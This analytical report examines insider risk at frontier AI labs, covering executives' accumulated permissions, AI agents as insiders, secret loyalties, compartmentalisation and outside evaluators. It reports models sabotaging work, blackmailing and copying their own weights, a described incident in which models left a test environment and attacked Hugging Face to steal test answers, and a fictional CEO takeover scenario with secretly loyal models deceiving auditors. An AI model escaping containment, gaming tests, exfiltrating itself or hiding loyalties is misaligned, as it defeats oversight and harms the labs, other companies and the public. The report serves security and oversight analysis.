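METR measured a time horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, near the limit of what its tasks could measure. If that horizon doubled every four months from 16 hours, models at the end of a twelve-month project could do tasks that take a person about 128 hours, or roughly three working weeks. If it doubled every seven months, they would reach about 53 hours. Five-year projections are too speculative to plan around, since nobody knows whether either trend will last that long.

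The time horizon is also an imperfect guide to how dangerous a model would be in a thief's hands. A 50 per cent success rate is too low for a theft in which one failed step sets off an alarm. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that Opus 4.5, an older model, had a horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes at that success rate, but only 27 minutes at 80 per cent. METR's tasks also have no security team trying to stop the model, and a long horizon doesn't mean that the model or the thief has a password or a place on the list of approvers.

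The measure can understate the danger too. An attacker can split a long operation into short tasks and retry those that fail without being noticed. An insider may need help with only one step, such as finding the right file.

Faster models should also shorten the security project. Suppose half of a twelve-month project is software work, and AI cuts that half from six months to three. The other half might be construction, hardware deliveries or background checks, which AI can do little to speed up. The project then lasts nine months, and at the faster rate the horizon grows by a factor of 4.8 instead of 8.

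This is a serious problem for SL5, the level meant to withstand the strongest states. RAND wrote in 2024 that reaching it would probably take help from the national security community and that some of the work "may require years". SecurityWeek reports that RAND expects the necessary measures to take up to five years to put in place, so a company that started in 2024 could finish as late as 2029. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first draft of detailed requirements, says companies have to start now for SL5 to be possible by 2028 or 2029, because they can't add the right buildings and hardware at short notice.

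*Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the frontier labs at roughly SL3 today, so they would need to move up two levels to reach SL5. That is one writer's judgement, and the break-ins of 2026 suggest it may be too high. RAND generally advises companies to finish one level before starting the next, but says those in a hurry may need to start the slowest work for the higher levels early.

None of this is a reason to delay the controls that matter most for ordinary employees. A second approval for copying weights, a short list of people who can make copies and a log that nobody can edit are all at SL3 or below. They require no new buildings, and a company that started today could have them in place long before the models had improved eightfold.

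### AI agents as insiders

An AI agent can also misuse its access without any human telling it to. Apollo Research's *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* argues that organisations should treat such systems as insiders. Apollo, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, defines insider risk as authorised access that leads to harm, whether or not anyone intended it. AI agents have authorised access wherever they work with confidential files, and in tests, models have sabotaged work, blackmailed people and tried to copy their own weights.

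Apollo was writing about US government agencies, and it cautions that bad behaviour in an artificial test doesn't show that a model will behave the same way in real use. It also found that most official US definitions of an insider refer to "a person", so programmes built on them may not cover AI. The EU has gone a little further. Delaney and colleagues note that signatories to its code of practice for general-purpose AI are asked to guard against insider threats that include models sabotaging systems or copying themselves.

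The clearest real case so far is the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI's models left a controlled test environment and carried out tens of thousands of automated actions against Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026). *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (Sherman, 2026) identifies the models as GPT-5.6 Sol and a second model that OpenAI called "even more capable". Fortune says the models came up with the plan themselves, to steal the answers to the test OpenAI was giving them. There is no sign that an employee wanted the attack. The models started from access that OpenAI had given them, but much of the harm fell on another company, and CISA's general definition of an insider threat would leave out that harm.

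Apollo overstates the similarity between the risks from AI models and from staff when it calls them "functionally indistinguishable". A company can test an agent with the same temptation a thousand times before trusting it, record everything it does and cut off its access in seconds, which it can't do with an engineer. But someone who secretly alters a model may change the behaviour of every agent that runs on it, while a spy who recruits an engineer gains only one insider. A secret loyalty in Anthropic's main research model, for example, could affect thousands of agents at once.

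Agents also make it harder to tell who was responsible. A dishonest employee could ask an agent for something harmful and blame the result on a malfunction. Logs therefore have to record who instructed the agent, the exact instructions, and what the agent did.

### The case that AI helps defenders more

The security team can use the same AI systems. An engineer might direct a few hundred agents without attracting attention, but the company can assign thousands to monitoring. AI could also read network records every day, including the kind in which Ding's uploads went unnoticed.

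AI may also weaken the main argument against strict controls, which is that they slow research down. Redwood notes that agents can work under fine-grained permissions without losing much time, although the same restrictions would waste a lot of a human researcher's time. If agents do most of the work, a lab could restrict access more tightly with less slowdown than it would face today.

Some evidence supports the defenders' case. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 major organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious software vulnerabilities in June 2026, more than three and a half times the monthly record before Claude Mythos Preview. OpenAI's security sprint also relied on agents to find flaws and write patches. Sherman describes how an open Chinese model helped defenders during the Hugging Face incident.

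These examples concern software flaws, which an employee with valid access may not need to exploit. They also don't show that defenders are fixing flaws before attackers can exploit them. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, the time between discovering a vulnerability and confirming that someone can exploit it has fallen from 9.7 months in 2022 to ten hours. Installing a patch within a week used to be quick, but a week is now much longer than that interval.

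The problem with monitoring employees and agents is false alarms. A monitor that checks a billion actions a month and wrongly flags one in 100,000 would raise 10,000 false alarms a month. If ten of those actions are sabotage and the monitor catches nine, investigators have to find the nine among roughly 10,000 alerts. More AI can help sort the alerts, but it will make mistakes too.

Defence also needs a share of the computing power. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that after the July attack, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power to build cyber defences. At Anthropic, safety work took about 6 per cent of the computing power used for AI research in a sample week in July, and about 12 per cent of the part used by AI-led research. Anthropic calls these figures conservative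 because it counted work as capability work if it helped safety and capabilities equally. Safety research is also broader than security, so the figures don't show how much computing power the company uses to watch for insider threats.

People who think AI favours defenders would need to show that monitors keep catching staged thefts and sabotage as both sides get better models. A lab could have trusted employees try to steal a dummy checkpoint with help from the latest agents, and repeat the exercise with every new generation, because a high catch rate against last year's agents would prove little. It would have to publish how many attempts succeeded and how long it took to catch the rest.

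Those who think insiders gain more also need more evidence, since most of their argument is still about what could happen. They would need to show that agents' permissions are getting broader, that people review a shrinking share of important changes, or that insiders in such tests succeed more often with each new model. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes metrics that would help, including some for whether oversight keeps pace with automated research. The labs alone hold most of the data, and either result could embarrass them. The tests would also need to cover executives who direct both the agents and the monitoring team.

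## How could an executive accumulate administrative permissions?

An executive at a frontier lab could end up with far more access than the job requires without breaking a rule. Founders may keep permissions from the company's early days, staff may make exceptions for the boss, and few people are in a position to revoke them. No public evidence shows a lab executive gathering permissions in order to misuse a model. The concern rests on how companies work, a documented abuse at Reddit, and a piece of fiction. The team behind the fiction guesses that the chance of a chief executive using AI to become a dictator is between 2 and 20 per cent.

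### Why an executive is a special kind of insider

Most defences against insiders assume that somebody above the insider wants to catch them. An engineer who copies a checkpoint has to get past the people who grant access, investigate misuse and set the security budget. Those people usually all report to the chief executive, directly or through a few managers. The chief executive can therefore ask for a file, and can also decide how much the company spends on detecting such requests.

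A board of directors can dismiss the chief executive, but directors depend on executives for much of what they know about the company. Tom Davidson, who studies these risks at the research organisation Forethought, said in a 2025 podcast episode, AXRP's *46 - Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, that he thinks few checks on the heads of AI companies are effective in practice. He admitted that he doesn't know exactly how the labs are organised internally.

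Executives also have authority, so their misuse of it can look like ordinary management. A chief executive can ask how the monitoring system works without attracting the attention an engineer might, because colleagues would probably assume the question was preparation for a meeting.

Many executives lack the technical skill to alter a model themselves, but capable AI agents could do that work for them.

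### Unrestricted models and secret loyalties

Labs have ordinary reasons to make unrestricted models, which don't refuse requests. To find out whether a model could help build a weapon, for example, testers need a version that will try. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report for Forethought, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) cite OpenAI's description of research models that answer even when the answer would be unsafe. They expect companies to limit access to such models as AI becomes more dangerous, but doubt that the limits would bind a chief executive.

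A company can still monitor an unrestricted model by recording every request. A model that refuses nothing and whose use isn't recorded is more worrying, because someone could plan a crime with it without leaving a transcript.

An AI system with a secret loyalty covertly serves one person or group. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon and colleagues, 2026) calls this person or group the principal and lists AI company executives among the possible principals. According to Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, these loyalties vary in what activates them, which can be a narrow trigger or the model's own reading of the situation, and in what the model then does, from one fixed action to whatever it judges useful. For example, a model that adds a flaw to a program when it sees a certain phrase would have a narrow trigger and a fixed action. Davidson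 and colleagues reserve the term "secret loyalty" for models that serve their principal reliably and flexibly, like a human spy.

Kwon and colleagues report that people can already train proof-of-concept secret loyalties into openly available models, and that auditors who can only question the model don't detect them. They also mention a deployed frontier model that regularly consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. That behaviour alone doesn't show that anyone trained the model to do it. Davidson and colleagues wrote in 2025 that it would be very difficult to put a secret loyalty into a prominent AI system without anyone noticing, partly because it would take so many technical staff. They expect this to become much easier as AI takes over the research.

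### Six ways that access builds up

When a company has ten employees, somebody has to hold the master passwords, and a founder is a sensible choice. A few years later the company may have thousands of employees and a security department, but nobody has much reason to bring up the founder's old account, because closing it could look like an accusation and it seems like a sensible backup.

During an outage or a break-in, a company may also give an executive broad temporary permissions, often called break-glass access, so that repairs don't have to wait for approvals. These permissions may stay in place afterwards, because everyone is tired and behind on other work, and the executive can reasonably argue that there will be another emergency. OpenAI said it reduced standing privileges after its agents attacked Hugging Face, so such privileges had evidently built up at OpenAI, though it didn't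 say who held them.

Subordinates also grant exceptions. Davidson and colleagues warn that chief executives could demand unmonitored access to the best models, arguing that it would make executives more productive or reduce the company's legal liability. The legal argument has some basis, since a court can order a company to hand over its logs and a cautious lawyer may prefer to keep fewer. An employee who receives such a request has to weigh a small departure from policy against annoying the person who decides their pay. Each employee may also see only one exception and never learn how many others there are.

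A confidential investigation gives an executive an even better reason to request administrative permissions. Real investigations need secrecy because the suspect might work in security or have friends who do. When OpenAI put a camera in its executive conference room to find out who had hidden a recorder there, it had good reason to tell very few people. But an employee who is told that a request is confidential can't ask a colleague whether it is normal. The employee can still check whether the request is for more than read access, because investigators need to read records but rarely need to change them or switch off the system that creates them.

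An executive can gain control over administrative permissions without changing their own, by choosing who holds them. An executive's job includes appointing a head of security and replacing a bad one. A new head who owes the post to the executive may approve requests that the previous one refused. This route is the hardest to detect in an access log because the executive's account gains no permissions.

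AI agents are the newest way for an executive to accumulate permissions. An assistant that keeps a chief executive informed needs to read reports, code and test results from across the company, and the simplest way to set it up is to let it use the executive's permissions. The executive may have forgotten half of these, but the agent can find and use them all. Replacing staff with agents matters even more, because the staff's permissions may pass to whoever directs the agents.

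| How access builds up | What an auditor would look for | Innocent explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Rights from the early days | Permissions older than the person's current role, unused for months | Nobody has tidied up |
| Emergency access | Rights still active after the incident has closed, with no end date | The repair is unfinished |
| Exceptions from subordinates | Many exceptions for one person, approved by people who report to them | The rule is badly designed and everyone needs exceptions |
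| A confidential investigation | No case number, nobody outside the executive's staff who knows of it, or rights to edit logs | The suspect works in the team that assigns case numbers |
| Control over appointments | A security manager who leaves soon after refusing a request, then a rise in approvals | The manager was bad at the job |
| Agents that inherit rights | An agent opening systems that its director has never used, or keeping access after a task ends | The agent's task was broad |

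Any one of these signs is weak evidence by itself. A better test is whether one person, with their agents and closest subordinates, could now complete an action that the company meant to divide between several people. For example, a chief executive whose old founder account can still edit the list of approvers could provide both of the approvals needed to copy a model's weights.

An executive who gathers permissions in advance also has fewer people left to persuade. Suppose an executive needs ten permissions, each controlled by a different employee who has a 90 per cent chance of agreeing and keeping quiet. The chance that all ten do so is about 35 per cent (0.9¹⁰). If the executive already holds eight of the permissions, only two people have to agree, and the chance rises to 81 per cent. These figures are invented, and employees who hear the same story from the same boss wouldn't decide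 independently, so 35 per cent is probably too low.

### What Reddit's chief executive did

In November 2016, Reddit's chief executive and co-founder, Steve Huffman, admitted that he had secretly edited other people's comments insulting him on one of the site's forums for Donald Trump supporters. He used his administrative powers to replace his own username with the names of the forum's leaders, so that the insults seemed to be aimed at them (Philadelphia Inquirer, *Reddit's CEO regrets trolling Trump supporters by secretly editing their posts*). He told the Washington Post, "I abused my power", and apologized (Yeung 2016, *Reddit CEO Apologizes for Editing Critical Comments Amid Pizzagate*).

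Reddit normally puts an asterisk next to an edited comment. The journalist Amelia Tait, quoted in *Reddit's CEO Edited User Comments* (2016), pointed out that the comments the CEO edited had no asterisk. She thought this was crucial because a court case two months earlier had involved a user's comments on the site. If an executive can change a comment without leaving a mark, nobody can be sure that the user wrote it.

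Huffman may have kept his permissions from Reddit's early days, but that is a guess. The case shows that a chief executive can secretly use administrative permissions for a petty reason. One possible check is to compare a record's current contents with its change history.

Reddit's users remembered what they had written, an advantage that a lab's staff might lack. If someone altered a training data file at a frontier lab, there might be no author who remembered the original, particularly if an AI agent had written it.

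Davidson sees similar behaviour at xAI, and alleged on AXRP that Elon Musk was "altering Grok's prompts" to promote political views he liked. xAI has publicly attributed the unauthorised changes of 2025 to an employee and an unnamed person. An owner who openly decides what a chatbot says would also differ from Huffman, who hid what he did.

### Kastner's scenario

AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* (October 2025) is a piece of fiction by Alex Kastner. It uses the timeline of the group's earlier scenario, AI 2027, in which an intelligence explosion happens within a few years.

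By July 2027 in the story, AI agents do most of the research at a company called OpenBrain. Its chief executive believes in what he is building and likes being in control. He expects the government to take over the project or push him aside. He has an unrestricted model that nobody monitors, so he talks to it about whether he could make the company's AI systems secretly loyal to him. He doesn't know how to do this himself and doesn't dare to ask his engineers, but the model can do the technical work if it has enough access.

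The chief executive already holds many administrative permissions, some of which he has collected over the past month in case he decides to act. The company has recently discovered Chinese spies, so he tells a few compliant employees in security and alignment that he is secretly investigating insider threats, and they give him the remaining access. Nobody compares what they have given him, because teams have learned from the spy scare not to talk to each other. Security was never a top priority because people worried it would slow progress. Once he has bypassed the company's oversight, his AI agents give its next model a secret loyalty to him, and that model passes the loyalty on to its successors.

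The government later revokes the executive's special access, but this makes no difference because the models are already loyal to him. He ends up as the real power behind an elected president.

Kastner's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* explicitly assumes that developers can give AI systems the goals they choose, but that nobody can reliably check which goals a system has. It also assumes that one company has a commanding lead, and that its chief executive wants power and takes the chance to gain it. In the version on the forum LessWrong, Kastner calls this scenario one of a few that seem about equally likely to him.

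The range of 2 to 20 per cent comes from the same piece. It runs from the lowest to the highest of the team members' guesses for the chance that a chief executive uses AI to become dictator. The guesses didn't come from a model or a survey. They assume that AI systems don't take over, so someone who thinks there is a 50 per cent chance of an AI takeover would have to halve them, to between 1 and 10 per cent. The team thinks the probability is higher if it includes seizures of power by small groups.

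Davidson gave a similar figure on AXRP, about 10 per cent for an AI-enabled coup in the United States, but it covers every route, including a coup by the president. He called it "very made up". To explain it, he imagined two uncertain steps with a 40 per cent chance each, which multiply to 16 per cent, and then wondered whether his answer should be higher. Guesses like these are evidence of how worried some specialists are, but not of whether the true figure is 1 per cent or 30 per cent.

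### Where permissions enter Forethought's three risk factors

Kastner drew heavily on the report by Davidson and colleagues, which identifies three ways advanced AI could make it easier for a small group to seize a country.

AI systems could be openly loyal to the leader of an institution. Even dictators depend on soldiers and officials who may refuse an order, and AI workers could remove that dependence. The report describes a scenario in which a lab replaces its senior engineers with an AI trained to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers ask for ethical limits as well, but management argues that these would reduce productivity. The important permission in this scenario is the right to decide whom the AI obeys. An executive with that right no longer needs to persuade engineers to carry out an instruction, even one to build a hidden loyalty into the next model.

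Secret loyalties are the second risk factor. To create one, someone must be able to alter how a model is trained and have enough control over the records and tests to keep others from noticing. A company normally divides these permissions between teams, so an executive's accumulated access matters most for this risk. Davidson and colleagues say the most significant security threat comes from insiders, especially senior executives who "might have or demand permissions".

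A few people could also have exclusive access to the most powerful AI. They might use it to plan strategy, find security flaws or design weapons while everyone else has something weaker. The relevant permissions are the right to use the best model without monitoring, the right to decide who else may use it, and control over computing power. Executives' jobs already give them much of this. The report also warns that automation could concentrate access further, because a company that doesn't need human researchers has less reason to let them use its best models.

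The three can reinforce each other. An executive with exclusive access to a strong model could use it to create secret loyalties, and secretly loyal models could hide their full abilities from everyone else.

An executive with these permissions inside a company would still be far from controlling a country. All three risk factors depend on AI far more capable than the systems of 2025, and the first two also depend on governments and armies using it widely. On AXRP, Davidson added that armies will probably rely on hundreds of different AI systems that interact in complicated ways, and that keeping hidden control over all of them might be impossible.

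### Would alignment work while detection fails?

The scenario depends on developers being good at giving an AI its goals but bad at checking them. AI Futures Project admits that these conditions conflict, because a developer who can't tell what an AI wants can't be sure of having set its goals correctly. A chief executive might believe a model serves him when it is only using him. The two situations would look the same from outside, which Kastner suggests might deter people from trying.

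Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, asked Davidson why the head of an AI lab, who already has a comfortable life, would accept even a one in 20 chance of handing the world to an AI with goals of its own. Davidson replied that a company might deploy its AI despite such a risk anyway, and that adding a secret loyalty might not increase the risk much. He also expects secret loyalties to become possible before AI systems can scheme by themselves, because a large research effort can teach a model to pass tests that it couldn't work out how to pass alone. But he accepted that a plotter would want to spread the AI through society faster than usual, and that a real fear of misalignment would discourage this.

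According to one reply to *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, a model's secret loyalty to the CEO may not stay under control, because a model that has learned to pass one set of values to its successor without the monitors noticing has learned to pass on any values. This is a serious problem for the CEO, but it does little to make anyone else safer.

The Foundation for American Innovation describes an experiment in which researchers planted a hidden goal in a model and asked teams of auditors to find it. Auditors succeeded only when they had the model's weights and training data. The team that could only put questions to the model failed, and most outside auditors have only that level of access. An executive who decides what auditors may see could therefore keep a model's loyalty hidden even if the methods for finding it worked well.

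The loyalty would also have to stay hidden for a long time. Davidson pointed out that somebody might run a new test on a stored copy of the model five years later, or look through the training records. He thought a company considering this might conclude, for most of an intelligence explosion, that it could get caught. He saw the technical hurdle as much higher for a company than for a president seizing power with openly loyal AI, because the president would have less to hide.

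An executive may not need secrecy, however. Kastner notes that a chief executive could add a vague rule about his own authority to the document that sets out how the model should behave. Employees might notice but do nothing, out of loyalty or because they felt powerless.

### Would one company be far enough ahead?

In the story, OpenBrain is three to six months ahead of its American competitors. Rival companies suspect its chief executive, and the government lets their AI systems examine OpenBrain's. They find nothing because OpenBrain's model is much more capable and can fool them. The inspection might have worked if the companies had been equally advanced.

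Davidson and colleagues think the risk would be serious even with several equally capable companies, but significantly higher with a single leader. They also argue that a lead of a few months could become enormous. Davidson estimates a 40 per cent chance that better software alone would produce three years' worth of progress, at recent rates, in the first four months after AI fully automates AI research. For comparison, ChatGPT came three years after GPT-2. The estimate is a forecast about something that has never happened, so it can't show whether the lead would be large enough.

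A reader of the AI Futures Project post asked what would happen if there were two or three equal rivals and only one or two had power-hungry leaders, and whether a chief executive could still succeed if the lab were well protected against insiders. The scenario answers neither question, but both matter more to a lab choosing its defences than the details of the scenario's ending.

### Would a leader want this?

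Kastner leaves readers to judge how likely a chief executive would be to want to seize power, and says any resemblance to real people is coincidental. Davidson and colleagues also make no claim about how many leaders would want to.

Their best answer is that an executive may gain the access before having any ambition to seize power. They think the most plausible plotter starts out wanting a moderate amount of power, and that some leaders would consider a coup only if they had an easy opportunity. An unrestricted model might even suggest it. If so, removing unnecessary permissions early might keep some leaders from ever plotting a coup, as well as obstructing those already determined to attempt one.

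People at the labs have worried about each other's ambitions for years. In an email that came out in Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever argued against any structure in which "you could become a dictator if you chose to". The email shows that the founders took the danger seriously, but not that any of them wanted to be a dictator.

### Could hidden influence really win a country?

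The longest argument in the LessWrong replies is about what happens after the chief executive has an AI loyal to him. One commenter doubted that slightly biased media and quiet sabotage of opponents could make him more than ten times as likely to rule. The commenter argued that TikTok was influential but could never have put a much more pro-Chinese candidate in power, because the losing side would have noticed that something was wrong.

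Kastner replied that the AI could tailor its influence to each person and coordinate these efforts, and that the chief executive starts out powerful and admired. Another commenter added that millions of copies working together wouldn't need to be better at politics than the best humans. After learning that AI 2027 describes this model as "wildly superhuman" at politics, the doubter accepted that the plan would then be more likely than not to work, but remained unsure how much such an AI could do. The disagreement is mostly about how much political power very capable AI would provide, and nobody has evidence on that yet.

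Less ambitious misuse, such as exploiting privileged access or slightly biasing the rules a model follows, depends on far fewer of these assumptions. An executive could use excess permissions to read a critic's messages, hide an embarrassing test result or have a model speak well of him. None of this requires a large lead over rivals or an AI that can deceive every auditor. Huffman did something similar when he edited users' comments on Reddit.

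## What do secrecy and compartmentalisation do to oversight?

Secrecy inside a lab limits what a spy can take, but it also limits who can notice misconduct, compare accounts or object. OpenAI has closed its sensitive projects to most of its staff, and in autumn 2026 it fired three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, which the researchers deny. Anthropic and OpenAI have both let in outside evaluators but withheld some relevant information from them. In the Manhattan Project, compartments limited some spies but did not stop them, and secrecy kept a Senate committee from asking questions. A lab can avoid much of this damage by hiding how a project works but not that it exists, what it is for or who belongs to it.

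### Fewer leaks and fewer complaints

Compartmentalisation reduces theft because fewer people know each secret and a spy in one project learns little about the others. But it also leaves fewer people who could notice misconduct, since a project's members are the most likely to see an executive misuse a model or to discover that he gave two of them different explanations.

Suppose a company admits *n* people to a project, each with a chance *p* of leaking its secrets and a chance *q* of reporting serious misconduct. If they act independently, admitting more people raises both the chance of at least one leak, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, and the chance of at least one report, 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. The table uses invented values of 0.1 per cent for *p* and 5 per cent for *q*.

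| People admitted | Chance of a leak | Chance that someone reports misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 100 | 10% | 99% |
| 20 | 2% | 64% |
| 5 | 0.5% | 23% |
| 20, including three overseers | 2% | 95% |

Cutting the project from 1,000 people to 100 removes most of the risk of a leak and barely reduces the chance that someone reports misconduct. Cutting it from 20 to five lowers the risk of a leak by only 1.5 percentage points, but lowers the chance of a report by 41 points. In the last row, each of the three overseers has a 50 per cent chance of reporting misconduct, because looking for it is their job.

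The chance of a report is probably lower than these figures suggest. A project's leader may choose people who already agree with him, and all their careers may depend on him. They also can't report what he hides from them.

### Who would know about a secret project

Suppose a lab admits 40 of its 2,000 employees to a project to build a new kind of model. The design works well, but the model writes out less of its reasoning, so the systems that monitor it have less to read. The executive who leads the project has also started using an unrestricted copy of the model without recording his requests.

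A researcher outside a secret project may know its code name and notice that computing time has become harder to get. If a member asks her for data "for the project", she can't easily check that the request is real.

How much the safety team knows depends on when the company involves them. If safety staff join only to test the finished model before release, other employees may already have used it for months. Staff who join earlier would learn about the missing reasoning, but they might never hear of the executive's private copy, because nobody plans to release it.

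The security team can see accounts, file names and transfers, so it could find the private copy. But only the executive's staff could tell the team whether the copy is a legitimate test version.

A board relies mostly on the chief executive for information about the company. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* summarises reports that OpenAI's directors tried to remove its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 after he allegedly misled them. He reportedly led one director to believe, falsely, that another wanted a third removed. Directors can check a claim like that by talking to each other, but they can't do the same for a claim about a secret project none of them has seen. A later investigation found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". According to the Washington Post, employees had no confidential way to give the investigators information.

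An outside evaluator sees only what its agreement with the company covers. If the agreement excludes the model's design, the evaluator could measure how much reasoning the current model writes out but not learn whether the next version will write out even less.

Government officials may know even less. Charnock and colleagues note that California requires developers to submit quarterly summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from internal use, but doesn't specify what they must disclose about the models they use internally. An official might read these summaries without learning that the project exists.

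In this example, several people outside the project each have only one piece of the evidence, and secrecy gives them a reason not to compare what they have seen.

### Information tenting at OpenAI

OpenAI calls its compartmentalisation "information tenting". City AM's *OpenAI's security crackdown signals new AI battle* (2025) reports that only people formally "read in" to a project can see or discuss its work. Even senior staff on different projects can't share details with each other. OpenAI also moved sensitive projects to isolated, offline systems and introduced fingerprint scans. The changes had been under way for months but intensified after DeepSeek released its competing model in January 2025. OpenAI said it was not responding to any particular breach.

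Tenting should work best for algorithmic secrets, because researchers can't let slip a method they have never heard of. It does little to stop someone inside the tent. OpenAI's tenting may also have had gaps, if staff were right about how much the company's shared code revealed.

City AM reports that the system frustrated some teams and slowed collaboration, but does not measure either effect. It also describes a concern that fear of spies could feed xenophobia, since much of Silicon Valley's technical staff is of Asian descent.

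Oversight depends most on who decides which people get access to a secret project. A leader who controls access can exclude anyone likely to object and call it a security measure. A rule giving the heads of safety and security access to every secret project would prevent this, but City AM doesn't say whether OpenAI has one.

### The dismissal of Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang

According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), the Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October 2026 that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. One of the three, Korbak, had been the main technical contact for METR, the nonprofit that investigated the attack on Hugging Face. Balesni worked on ways to detect misaligned models, and Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which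 are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

The background is a disagreement about chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, which researchers read for signs of misbehaviour. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article published in Hindustan Times, reports that in summer 2026 some AI company staff discussed new designs that would reason for longer but write down fewer steps. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research wrote a proposal asking companies not to adopt them. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel whose members included the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

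Balesni and others at OpenAI then wrote a similar proposal. Balesni says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He also says OpenAI had authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about it, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it.

On 1 September, the news site The Information claimed that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but made less of its thinking visible. Pachocki called the reporting "confused". Within weeks, OpenAI began investigating the leak, and Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. Security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their chats with Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, to disappear. A week later, OpenAI called the three into simultaneous meetings and fired them.

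The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces OpenAI's statement of 9 October. The company said it had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a significant breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers had described. It said the firings were unrelated to raising safety concerns, and that it would continue to forgive good-faith mistakes. A spokeswoman later said that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the firings.

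Korbak, Wang and Balesni had published their account the day before in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's safety committees and an advisory council. They deny leaking to The Information, say they don't know who did, and say its article damaged their effort to get companies to agree on limits. They also say OpenAI was still developing its rules for outside investigators during the Hugging Face inquiry, and that Korbak tried to follow the rules as they stood. According to Korbak, OpenAI told him only that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, gave no details and put nothing in writing. He believes the real reason was his warnings that people were losing the ability to monitor AI agents' reasoning. Greenblatt also denies being the source.

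OpenAI gave Wang a different reason, that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She says she had permission to access it for recruiting and had asked OpenAI to remove that access nearly a year earlier. By her account, the IT department never did, and the executive's messages appeared in her inbox among her own. In September she opened a sensitive one by mistake and told the executive within minutes. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself, so it is unclear what the company objected to.

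If Wang is right, OpenAI left an unnecessary permission open for most of a year, which is what least privilege is supposed to prevent. Email logs could help settle the question by showing whether she opened one message and promptly reported it, which would support her account, or read the executive's mail over a long period, which would support OpenAI's.

The public evidence doesn't show who is right about the rest. OpenAI appears not to have published the findings of its investigation, perhaps to protect the same secrets it accuses the researchers of mishandling. Korbak calls disappearing messages a "basic security best practice", and they protect a conversation if someone later steals the phone. But they also destroy a record that could have helped clear the researchers. The researchers' argument that they had no motive to leak is not conclusive, because someone worried about models that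 hide their reasoning might want the public to know. OpenAI could support its claim that the policies were clear by publishing the rules that applied in August.

Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outside organisations or raise safety concerns. His account is second-hand and he is in a dispute with the company, but it is plausible, because employees who don't know what the three did wrong can't tell what to avoid. Open disagreement had been common at OpenAI, where 394 employees had signed the petition Pacing the Frontier by the time of the letter. A sharp fall in the number who sign such petitions or speak to evaluators would be better evidence of fear.

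Korbak and colleagues also worried that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to give outside evaluators less access. OpenAI says it is finalising contracts with several evaluators. On 22 October it confirmed that METR and Redwood had already examined its monitoring. That work ended in August, before the dismissals, so it doesn't show whether OpenAI has become less willing to give access. METR has since hired Greenblatt, which could make an agreement with OpenAI harder to reach.

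### What outside evaluators can see

Evaluators can examine information that a company won't publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that publishing some evidence about its models would help malicious actors or competitors, so evaluators study it in private and publish their conclusions. On 15 October, Anthropic said it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access".

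Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or company practices, but it can require narrow redactions. METR can object to these publicly without revealing what they cover.

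Excluding architecture is the most important of these limits, because the designs that Balesni wanted companies to avoid were architectures. An evaluator who can't see the architecture may find out that a model has become harder to monitor only once it is running. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic fears leaks because evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic says it will generally try to share architecture details when the stakes justify it, after internal approval, so the decision remains with Anthropic.

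METR also compartmentalises its work. Even its researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see what the six-person team is doing. METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and says limiting who knows what reduces the risk from its own insiders (METR, 2026). The companies' concern about leaks is reasonable. In August, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key that let them use public AI models through its account, and had later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

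OpenAI's pilot was shorter and narrower. Over three weeks, one person from METR and one from Redwood tested how OpenAI monitors its AI agents (Rein and Kaufman, 2026, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*). They could read the company's code, internal documents and monitor settings, and they interviewed about a dozen staff. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI staff accompanied the two evaluators on site, and the evaluators' OpenAI-issued computers never left the building.

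The evaluators' 61-page report went to OpenAI's researchers and security staff. The public received only a broad summary, published ten weeks after the exercise ended. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators had agreed not to disclose the redactions independently. METR said that OpenAI had redacted some findings, but readers can't judge how important those findings were.

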